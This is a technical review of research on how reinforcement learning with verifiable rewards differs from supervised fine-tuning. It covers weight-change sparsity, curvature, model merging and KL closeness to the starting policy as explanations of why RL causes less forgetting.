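The mini-batch correction for SGD assumes that all batches come from the same loss. Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, an unfinished blog post from Princeton, extended it to reinforcement learning by treating responses with positive and negative advantages as two losses, L⁺ and L⁻. GRPO normally adds their gradients and takes one step. Suppose instead that it takes one step on each loss, in random order. By the same calculation as for mini-batches, the average result to second order is

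w − η∇(L⁺ + L⁻) + ½η²∇(∇L⁺·∇L⁻)

A single combined step lacks the last term, which moves the weights towards regions where making good responses more likely and making bad ones less likely require similar changes.

This bias need not favour flatness. In the two-answer policy, encouraging the right answer and discouraging the wrong one both raise the logit. The product of the two gradients is p(1 − p)(a² + b²), so increasing it at a given p means increasing a² + b². The imbalance identity gives the same result. At p = 0.5 each loss has a signal of 0.5, so two separate steps shrink the imbalance by a fraction of about 0.5η², while one combined step shrinks it by η². In the earlier examples with conflicting labels, mini-batches favour flat solutions because the mini-batch gradients point in opposite directions at the minimum.

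In a preliminary test, Shigida and Yu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on correct solutions to school mathematics problems and on corrupted versions of them. Training soon diverged when each step combined the two, but not when steps alternated between them. However, the alternating run used half the step size of the combined run, rather than the factor of about 0.7 they had intended to take from another paper's rule. The smaller steps alone might have kept it stable. Both runs also used fixed solutions written by other models, so the test provides little evidence about RLVR. Standard GRPO takes the combined step, so the extra term does not arise within a single update.

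### Regret and the local learning coefficient

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied the reward landscape with the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Their loss is the regret, the best achievable expected reward minus the agent's own. They extended Watanabe's theory to an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over policies and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, this learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

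nG + λ ln n

where G is the regret and λ is the local learning coefficient. Early on, a simple policy with a low λ can win despite its higher regret. If a better policy has a regret lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10, the learner switches to it after about 9,100 episodes.

They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent was a convolutional network trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, without a baseline. It typically learned in stages, with a sudden drop in regret between one and the next:

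| Stage | Behaviour | Average λ over 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

As the agent improved, it moved to less degenerate solutions, meaning that the volume of weights around them shrinks faster. The theory predicts this as a trade-off between simplicity and reward, whereas a general pull towards flat regions would not by itself predict it. However, Elliott and colleagues note that nobody has established how their idealised learner relates to SGD.

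Another result is closer to the conjecture about curvature. λ fell gradually during the last stage of every run, although the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy, which resembles the drift that label noise causes along a curve of minima.

The two-answer policy illustrates one possible source of the noise behind such a drift. If both answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and there is no baseline, the average gradient is zero but the mean of g² is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at p = 0.5. The noise continues until the policy, by chance, strongly favours one answer. The mouse usually has several shortest paths to the cheese, so its training could have this kind of noise, though Elliott and colleagues did not test this explanation. GRPO would remove this noise, because every advantage is zero when all the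 responses in a group earn the same reward. If this noise caused the drift, the result would not carry over to the usual form of RLVR.

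## Where reinforcement learning moves a language model's weights

Researchers have rarely measured curvature during RLVR, but they can easily compare a model's weights before and after training, because developers often publish both. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison for 15 fine-tuned models and concluded that RLVR avoids the principal directions of the weight matrices, while SFT targets them. Their study is the main evidence for the conjecture that RLVR and SFT respond differently to curvature.

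The singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. W maps an input along vᵢ to an output along uᵢ, multiplied by the singular value σᵢ. The principal directions are the uᵢ and vᵢ with the largest σᵢ.

### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain RLVR's weight changes in three stages, which they call gates. The first limits how far one update can change the model's behaviour. Suppose the aim is to maximise the reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The best distribution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a model is right half the time, right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is 10, the improved distribution is right 52.5% of the time. A small update that fits the model to this distribution moves it by at most about the KL divergence between the improved distribution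 and the current model.

For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is again the average of s sᵀ for scores s. If the eigenvalues of F are at least μ in the directions of the update, a divergence of K limits the length of Δ to about √(2K/μ). This limit is loose when μ is tiny, also applies to small SFT steps, and does not determine the direction of Δ.

The second gate is supposed to determine the update's direction. For a given KL divergence, an update can go further in directions where F has small eigenvalues. A divergence of 0.005 allows a move of 0.01 in a direction with eigenvalue 100, and 0.1 in a direction with eigenvalue 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that training therefore favours directions of low curvature and leaves the principal directions nearly intact. They cite standard theorems showing that a change ΔW whose largest singular value is ε shifts every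 singular value by at most ε and rotates the top k directions by an angle whose sine is at most ε/γ. Here γ is the gap between the kth singular value and the next.

These theorems hold for any small change, including one along the principal directions. They leave room for larger changes in flat directions, but that doesn't mean training will move the weights that way. The policy gradient is an average of the scores, weighted by advantage. On average, the scores have their largest components in directions where F is large, so the gradient may well be steepest there. Dividing the gradient by F would steer training towards flat directions, but AdamW does something only loosely similar, one weight at a time. The claim about direction therefore depends on the experiments, because the proofs cover only how far the weights move.

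The third gate is rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At the step size of 10⁻⁶ that Zhu and colleagues used, this takes about 60 AdamW updates in the same direction, compared with about eight for a weight of 0.002.

### How many weights change

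Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of the stored weights were identical before and after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. Some of their models were:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 68.3% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
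| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long run on mixed tasks (ProRL-v2) | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on mathematics | 91.7% |

The 14-billion-weight pair is the best comparison, because both models have the same starting point and reached similar scores on mathematics.

Mukherjee and colleagues had already reported sparse updates in a 2025 paper, which they summarise in *Do We Need Adam?* as finding that reinforcement learning changes only about 20% of the weights. Zhu and colleagues dispute both the measurement and the explanation. The earlier method counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 10⁻⁵, whatever its size, so it missed a 1.5% change to a weight of 0.0005. The choice of rule greatly affects the measured sparsity. For DeepScaleR, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the fixed threshold in *Sparsity Curse* and found 77.4% of the weights unchanged, compared with the 53.8% in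 the table.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the view that many gradients are zero to the 2025 paper. When they raised the step size, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite other researchers who found that it mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits. Mukherjee and colleagues now give a similar account, in which many updates are tiny and rounding hides them. So most weights counted as unchanged received updates too small to register, and the count depends on the step size and the length of the run as well as on the training method. With the fixed threshold, Wu and colleagues found one SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one RLVR model, from a different starting point, with only 46.5%.

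### Which weights change

To test whether RLVR tends to change particular weights, which sparsity alone would not show, Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in either. In one block of the network, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the runs had changed weights independently. The changed weights also formed stripes along rows or columns, which appeared early in training and persisted.

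The overlap is clearly above chance, but rounding can produce some of it. The same weights were small at the start of all five runs, and rounding is least likely to erase changes to small weights. The comparison also covers only RLVR, so it doesn't rule out a similar pattern in SFT.

The same problem affects the evidence that RLVR avoids principal weights. Zhu and colleagues identified these weights by rebuilding each matrix from its largest singular values and selecting the largest entries in the reconstruction. RLVR had changed these weights less often than chance predicts, and small weights more often. Excluding principal weights that were small in the original matrix further reduced the overlap with the changed weights. But entries that are large in the reconstruction are usually large in the original matrix too, and rounding hides changes to large weights, so one would expect this pattern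 even if training moved every weight equally.

A training experiment by Zhu and colleagues depends less on counting. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests. After 320 steps, the average was 53.8% when they trained only the principal half of the weights, 55.4% when they trained only the other half, and 57.4% when they trained all of them. After 500 steps, the averages were 55.4%, 56.9% and 58.6%. Both times, training the principal half scored about 1.5 points lower than training the other half. Weight size may again be part of the reason, because AdamW moves all weights by similar amounts, so large weights change proportionally less.

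The measurements of singular vectors avoid the counting problem. RLVR barely changed the singular values and rotated the principal directions only slightly. SFT changed both much more, including in the 14-billion-weight pair with similar mathematics scores. However, the theorems behind the second gate predict more rotation after any larger weight change. Showing that the two methods tend to move the weights in different directions would require comparing updates of equal length.

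Zhu and colleagues found the same small rotations in models trained to use tools, and in models trained with DPO and with SimPO, a similar method. DPO and SimPO use fixed pairs of responses, so a model can show this pattern without training on its own fresh samples.

### The rotation test

Zhu and colleagues also tried to test directly whether the pretrained model's geometry steers RLVR. In an attention layer, one matrix produces vectors that another takes as input. Rotating the output of the first and the input of the second together leaves the layer's function unchanged. They did this in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, shuffled the attention heads in one of them, and then ran RLVR. They compared which weights changed with those changed in an ordinary run, and the overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers but stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the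 geometry is the source of the bias.

But the rotation leaves the curvature unchanged. Each setting of the weights has the same loss and reward as its rotated counterpart, so the Hessian keeps all its eigenvalues. Plain gradient descent would follow a rotated copy of its original path, which changes different entries of the matrix. After a 45° rotation, for example, a change to one weight becomes equal-sized changes to two. The overlap would therefore fall even if training took the same route, unless one undid the rotation before comparing. The experiment shows that the positions of the changed weights depend on the coordinates, but it cannot show that curvature determines them.

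### From principal directions to curvature

Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a proxy for high curvature instead of measuring the Hessian, which they thought would take too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning. They justified the proxy with a 2025 study of SFT by Zihang Liu and colleagues, in which disturbing the principal weights sharply reduced a model's reasoning performance. This suggests that those weights matter for the model's existing abilities, but it doesn't measure the reward's curvature.

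A matrix's singular values can be a poor guide to curvature. For a single linear layer with squared loss, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so the singular vectors of W contain no information about it. With two layers, the layer with the larger singular value can have the lower curvature. At (10, 0.1) on the curve ab = 1, for example, the curvature is 0.01 for a and 100 for b. Singular values may be a better guide in networks whose layers have similar strengths, but researchers would have to check this for each model.

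The closest evidence about curvature comes from training with adapters. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices. PiSSA is a variant that builds this product from the principal directions of the original weights. Zhu and colleagues compared the two at three step sizes. PiSSA showed no clear gain over LoRA, and it often collapsed early at the larger step sizes. One would expect this collapse if the principal directions were sharply curved, but the starting values could also explain it. LoRA starts with one of its two matrices at zero, whereas PiSSA starts with both well away from zero. A gradient step on a and b changes their product ab in proportion to a² + b², so the same step size can produce a much larger change under PiSSA.

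Even if RLVR moves the weights in directions of low curvature, they may still end up in a region of high curvature. For example, moving along the curve ab = 1 from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) always means moving in a direction of zero curvature, but it raises the sharpness from 2 to 100. The bias of GD and SGD concerns the curvature where training ends. *The Path Not Taken* is about the directions in which the weights move during training, so its evidence does not establish that RLVR has an analogous bias.

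### Plain SGD in place of AdamW

Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW with SGD without momentum. This usually works badly for transformers, but in GRPO training on mathematics the two optimisers did about equally well. The table gives average scores on six tests, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens:

| Model | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 |
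| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 |

On programming tasks, SGD's first-attempt success rate was about 8 percentage points higher. In a longer, 500-step run on synthetic puzzles, its score was 0.6 to 1.5 points lower.

SGD also changed far fewer weights than AdamW, about 0.01% in Qwen3-8B compared with 9%. The paper's abstract puts the figure for SGD below 0.02%, but the paper reports up to 0.46% in other runs. These counts leave out changes smaller than the disputed threshold of 10⁻⁵. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that AdamW's rescaling enlarges tiny updates that rounding would otherwise hide.

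A common explanation for SGD's failure in other transformer training is that curvature differs greatly between parts of the network, so no single step size suits them all. SGD's success in reinforcement learning could mean that the reward landscape is gently curved, or only that its curvature differs less between parts. The differences may also be just as large but unimportant in a run of 270 steps that barely moves the weights.

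SGD needed a much larger step size η than AdamW, so its stability limit of 2/η can be used to bound the curvature. If a run is stable at η = 0.1, for example, the sharpness of the loss is probably below 20 wherever the weights stay for long. This inference fails if gradient clipping keeps the run stable, or if the run ends before an instability can grow. The number of changed weights doesn't bound the curvature. SGD moves the weights with the largest gradients furthest, and the model's outputs may be most sensitive to those weights.

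To explain their result, Mukherjee and colleagues measured Adam's divisor √ν and found that its standard deviation across weights was 22 times as large in SFT as in RLVR. But Adam's rescaling depends on the ratios between the values of √ν. Making every gradient 22 times smaller would shrink the standard deviation by the same factor without changing those ratios.

They also compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones, which helps show which method corresponds to SGD in the conjecture. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the low value to a landscape that changes as the policy changes. Gradient noise is a simpler explanation, since two noisy estimates of the same gradient are nearly perpendicular when there are billions of weights. In a fixed landscape, a cosine of 0.997 would mean that noise made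 up less than 1% of the gradient's squared length. These results suggest that reinforcement learning is the noisier method and SFT resembles full-batch GD, though one comparison is too little to generalise from.

### Rescaling or rotation

The LessWrong post behind the conjecture proposes a different contrast: reinforcement learning rescales a fixed set of directions, while SFT rotates them. The directions in question are not those of the weight matrices. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The product JJᵀ, called the neural tangent kernel, records how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another. For two examples with kernel

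(1, 0.5; 0.5, 1)

the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The model therefore learns a change that both examples share three times as fast as one that sets them apart. Rescaling would alter these speeds, while rotation would alter which combinations of examples the model learns together.

The kernel is related to curvature because, at a solution with zero squared error, the Hessian is proportional to JᵀJ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel, JJᵀ. The post uses the kernel rather than the Hessian because the kernel does not depend on the loss, and it treats the principal directions of the weight matrices as an easily computed substitute for the kernel's top eigenvectors.

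The post describes the proposal as likely to hold over short periods of training but uncertain over longer ones. It argues that the contrast probably doesn't come merely from the smaller number of samples in reinforcement learning, because it seems to be present in individual batches. The post leaves open whether a KL penalty is responsible.

As a claim about the weight matrices, the proposal is only half right. The principal directions do rotate less under RLVR, but Zhu and colleagues found that the singular values barely change, so there is little sign of rescaling. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found nearly constant singular values under both methods. They trained two models on tasks such as a card game in which four cards must combine to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the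 harder test.

Accuracy on the harder test peaked early in SFT and then fell, although accuracy under the original rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning then recovered much of the lost accuracy but did not exceed the peak. Jin and colleagues report that both the decline and the recovery tracked rotations of the singular vectors. If so, reinforcement learning also works by rotating these vectors, but more slowly. Their finding about SFT conflicts with the large changes in singular values that Zhu and colleagues saw.

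Neither study measured the kernel, so neither refutes the proposal in its original form. In a single linear layer, for instance, J depends only on the inputs, so the kernel stays fixed however far the singular vectors of W rotate.

### What happens when models are merged

Merging combines the weights of separately trained models, most simply by averaging them. If RLVR kept models in a broad flat region, averaging two of them should do little harm. Wu and colleagues found the opposite. They averaged pairs of models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested them on GSM8K and another mathematics test, MATH:

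| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Two RLVR models | 87.3% and 90.8% | 72.5% and 80.1% |
| Their average | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Two SFT models | 86.8% and 86.2% | 71.5% and 45.5% |
| Their average | 94.2% | 71.9% |

The weight changes of the two RLVR models were almost perpendicular. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, since two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts. If two perpendicular changes are equally long, the average of the models is closer to the starting point than either model is. But the average did worse than both models and the starting model, so accuracy must dip somewhere between the three, which is hard to reconcile with a flat region.

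Wu and colleagues conclude that SFT models share flat basins and RLVR models do not. However, the curvature they report is of a density of the models' internal activity, projected onto two dimensions, not of a loss. The models were also public releases with different training histories, and one of the SFT models was far worse at MATH than the starting model, so averaging could easily recover lost accuracy. But on GSM8K, the averaged SFT model clearly beat both of the models that were averaged.

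Controlled training gave the opposite result. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks with either SFT or GRPO, then merged models from different tasks in pairs. Averaging reduced performance by 22% for SFT and 17% for GRPO. With TIES, a method that discards small changes and resolves sign conflicts, performance fell by 19% and 7%. GRPO models also merged better at 3 billion and 24 billion weights. Because the starting models and tasks were the same, this is better evidence about the training methods than a comparison of public releases. But the two studies do not contradict each other outright, because Ren and colleagues merged models from different tasks, while the RLVR models in the table had both learned mathematics.

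GRPO's advantage in the controlled study doesn't require a flatter landscape. For mathematics, the total weight change had length 6.50 after SFT and 0.78 after GRPO. If the curvature were the same, the quadratic formula for forgetting would predict about 69 times as much damage from adding the SFT change to another model as from adding the GRPO change. SFT on responses sampled from the original model gave a length of 2.36, so the source of the data accounts for much of the difference in length. Ren and colleagues also moved each model in a random direction by the same distance as merging had moved it, which hardly affected either the SFT or the GRPO models. The SFT models lost accuracy specifically in the direction of the other task's update, which suggests a conflict between tasks rather than a generally sharper minimum.

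## The explanation from staying close to the starting policy

In Ren and colleagues' merging experiments, GRPO changed the weights much less than SFT did, and SFT on the original model's own responses fell in between. This suggests an explanation of low forgetting that doesn't involve curvature. Reinforcement learning trains on responses the model already gives, so the model's behaviour ends up close to where it started.

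Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made the main case for this explanation. They measured closeness by the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the trained policy π,

KL(π₀‖π) = average of log(π₀(y)/π(y)) over responses y from π₀

on prompts from the new task. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They measured forgetting on six tests of other abilities, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Rewards were 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

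For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on new and old tasks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones, while SFT caused more forgetting as performance on the new task improved, especially in mathematics. The language-model runs used step sizes of 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO and 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, so smaller steps probably don't explain the whole difference. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a similar contrast in robot-control models that learn several tasks in sequence.

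Shenfeld and colleagues tested what predicts forgetting using a small network that they could train to convergence. The network labelled pictures of handwritten digits, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on digits and clothing pictures together, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. They collected about 500 networks per method, including checkpoints from partway through training, and fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each candidate predictor.

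| Predictor | Share of the variance in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Networks trained with SFT and networks trained with reinforcement learning fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(π₀‖π). The relationship was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Longer training or larger steps could explain the correlation, since either can increase both KL and forgetting.

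### SFT on the closest correct labels

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by changing the labels used for SFT. Ordinary SFT used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. For comparison, they drew labels from the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting model's predictions. This distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities for the correct labels and rescales them to sum to 1.

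For example, suppose the starting model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and is wrong the other 10% of the time. Always answering 0 would put the model at a KL(π‖π₀) of ln(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats. Choosing randomly between 0 and 4 would cost 1.02 nats, and the closest correct distribution, with 0.2 on each even label, costs only 0.11. (KL(π₀‖π) would be infinite in all three cases, because π rules out labels that π₀ allows.)

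SFT on the closest labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When SFT used labels produced by a network trained with reinforcement learning, the resulting network performed the same on both tasks as the network that produced the labels.

These results are evidence against the idea that low forgetting comes from something specific to reward gradients. SFT on the closest labels has no reward, gives no negative weight to wrong answers and doesn't sample from the network during training. If low forgetting came from reward gradients avoiding high curvature, changing the labels alone should not have given SFT the same advantage. The LessWrong commenter accepted evidence of this kind but still attributed low forgetting to curvature.

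The experiment doesn't rule out every role for curvature. Labels that vary randomly among five digits keep the gradient noise from fading, and this noise could move the weights towards flatter solutions. The runs lasted at most two epochs, which leaves little time for this movement, but only measuring the curvature could rule it out. The labels closest to the starting policy were tested only in the small digit network, because nobody can list all the correct responses of a language model.

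### Why policy gradients make small changes

Let J be the probability that the current policy π answers correctly, and let π* be π restricted to the correct answers and rescaled. For any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π*) + ln(1/J)

The last term does not depend on q, so π* is the closest policy that is always correct. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, a policy-gradient step moves the weights in the same direction as an SFT step on samples from π*. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that repeatedly computing π* and fitting the policy to it leads to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL(π‖π₀). The proof assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, which neural networks generally do not. It also assumes that each fit is nearly complete, but policy-gradient methods usually take only one or a few steps before sampling again.

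A model with three possible answers shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose two answers are correct, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and the wrong answer has probability 0.4. The policy gradient changes the logit of answer y in proportion to π(y)(R(y) − J), so the more likely correct answer gains faster. If the steps are exact and very small, the correct answers have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.11 when the model reaches 99% accuracy. The policy closest to the starting policy with the same accuracy would give them 0.66 and 0.33. The policy gradient's solution has a KL(π‖π₀) of 0.59 nats, compared with the minimum of 0.46, while SFT that raised the second answer to 99% would give about 1.5. In this example, the policy gradient stays fairly close to the starting policy but doesn't find the closest solution.

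Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from lowering the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry task, REINFORCE trained only on the model's own correct responses and caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which used fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses from other models, behaved like SFT. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than the use of negative examples.

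### Separating on-policy data from the other ingredients

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and measured how much accuracy it lost on other tasks, on average. When they trained the 8-billion-weight Llama on MMLU, SFT on a larger model's responses gained 11.1 points on MMLU but lost an average of 38.5 on the other tasks. GRPO gained 14.6 points and REINFORCE gained 8.6, both with no average loss on the other tasks. REINFORCE uses no advantage estimate, so low forgetting doesn't require one. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

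Generating fresh data during training made a larger difference. SFT on correct responses from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but when Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of every epoch, SFT reached at least comparable accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. They tested this on two Qwen models and two of the tasks.

The failure of SFT on the initial model's own responses seems to contradict the experiment with the closest labels, since the initial model's correct responses are samples from the closest correct policy. But a model can overfit a handful of samples and move far from the distribution they came from. The KL measurements support this for the smaller Llama model, though they also show that KL does not fully determine forgetting:

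| Model and target task | Training | KL(π₀‖π) | Accuracy lost on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, MMLU | SFT, initial model's responses | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| | SFT, larger model's responses | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | SFT, initial model's responses | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | SFT, larger model's responses | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | SFT, initial model's responses | 796.7 | 25.3 |
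| | SFT, larger model's responses | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every group. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the one with the higher KL forgot slightly less in all three groups. GRPO on Countdown reached a KL of 70.6 without forgetting, whereas a Qwen model with a KL of 3.0 lost 14 points. Comparing different tasks may explain part of this difference, since KL can grow with response length. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52 across all the models, methods and tasks for which Chen and colleagues report KL.

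*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a stronger exception: a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL. The RL model also kept more of the attention heads that the original model had used for the earlier task. Models with similar outputs can therefore have changed differently inside, and a low KL on the new task isn't always necessary for low forgetting.

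*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in SFT to tokens where the model confidently predicts a different token from the one in the training data. Such tokens are rare in the model's own samples. Excluding them from the SFT loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that, for a linear classifier, even a preference for one correct wording over another can cause forgetting. The classifier has two classes, each with several equally correct labels that stand for different ways of expressing the same answer. If the teacher prefers some labels, SFT also learns that preference, and on certain inputs the preference can outweigh the evidence for the correct class. Policy-gradient training with exact expectations creates no such preference if the model starts without one.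 Likewise, the two correct answers in the three-answer example above would have stayed equally likely if they had started that way.

### Generalisation to new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the methods on changed versions of the training task. They used the card game in which four cards must make 24, and a navigation task in which the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use directions such as left and right. They started from an SFT checkpoint of an 11-billion-weight Llama model and continued with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. The table gives results under the new rules, as success rates for cards and accuracy per step for navigation:

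| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Much of this difference comes from forgetting. The navigation checkpoint could already follow the new rule most of the time, and further SFT destroyed that ability. Reinforcement learning failed, however, when Chu and colleagues applied it to the card game without any SFT first, and it could not restore performance under new rules after too much SFT.

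Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that SFT models had learned to ignore instructions that never changed during training. In one test, they gave a model new instructions but scored its answers by the old rule, and it often did nearly as well as on the original task. Varying the instructions during SFT mostly fixed this. Adding worked reasoning helped on harder puzzles, and using both methods matched or beat reinforcement learning.

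The amount of data also matters, and SFT often uses only one response per question. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct response per question did worse. When they gave SFT as many responses as GRPO had used, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it generalised about as well as GRPO. SFT on a mixture of 90% responses from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better than GRPO.

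Some of the apparent failures may come from how the answers were formatted. After SFT on the larger model's responses, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 10%.

In both studies, the best SFT models were trained on responses written by models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The results show that a model can acquire the same generalisation through SFT on suitable data, but not that a model trained only with SFT could have written those responses. The results are still hard to reconcile with the view that the SFT gradient itself leads to solutions that generalise badly. The match between the data and the model may also matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model forgot more than a Qwen model after SFT on responses from a larger Qwen model.

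### How closeness in KL relates to curvature

The KL and curvature explanations overlap because the KL divergence itself has a curvature. For a small weight change Δ, KL(π₀‖π) is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, the formula behind Zhu and colleagues' first gate. The matrix F is the Fisher information, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes as the local curvature of the KL divergence. Expanding log π to second order in Δ gives this formula because, over the starting policy's responses, the score averages to zero and −∇² log π averages to F.

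Moving the weights by 0.2 gives a KL of 2 nats along a direction with F = 100 but only 0.02 nats along one with F = 1. So a small KL can mean that training moved the weights a short distance or moved them in flat directions.

This relationship also suggests why KL on the new task might predict forgetting of old ones. By the quadratic formula, forgetting is about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of the old loss, so KL and forgetting rise together if Δ lies in directions to which the model is sensitive on both tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic explanation of the link, and one of their results fits this explanation poorly. They measured the change in the weights, weighted by Fisher information from the old task, which should approximate ΔᵀHΔ, but this measure explained only 58% of the variance in forgetting. The weights may have moved too far for the quadratic approximation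 to hold, as in the experiments by Watts and colleagues. The measure would also have missed interactions between weights if it used one Fisher value per weight.

*MixSD* (2026) reports evidence in favour of curvature from fine-tuning that teaches a model new facts. It compares the Fisher curvature along an update with the average over all directions:

R = (ΔᵀFΔ/‖Δ‖²) / (trace of F / number of weights)

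If two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, R is 1.98 for a move of any length along the first and 0.02 for a move of any length along the second. The paper reports that the direction of an update predicted forgetting much better than its size did. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that the principal directions of the weight matrices overlap strongly with directions of high Fisher information. This gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' use of principal directions as a proxy for curvature, at least for the SFT loss.

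Measuring the length of Δ and the curvature along it separately would show how reinforcement learning keeps KL low. If its updates are shorter than those of SFT but lie in directions that are no flatter, their length is enough to explain the difference in KL. If they are equally long but lie in flatter directions, curvature is involved. The choice of data could still be the reason, because responses to which the model already assigns high probability may require little change in the sensitive directions. SFT on fresh samples from the model should then produce updates in equally flat directions. If SFT and reinforcement learning still differed with the same responses and the same KL, that would suggest a cause specific to reward gradients.

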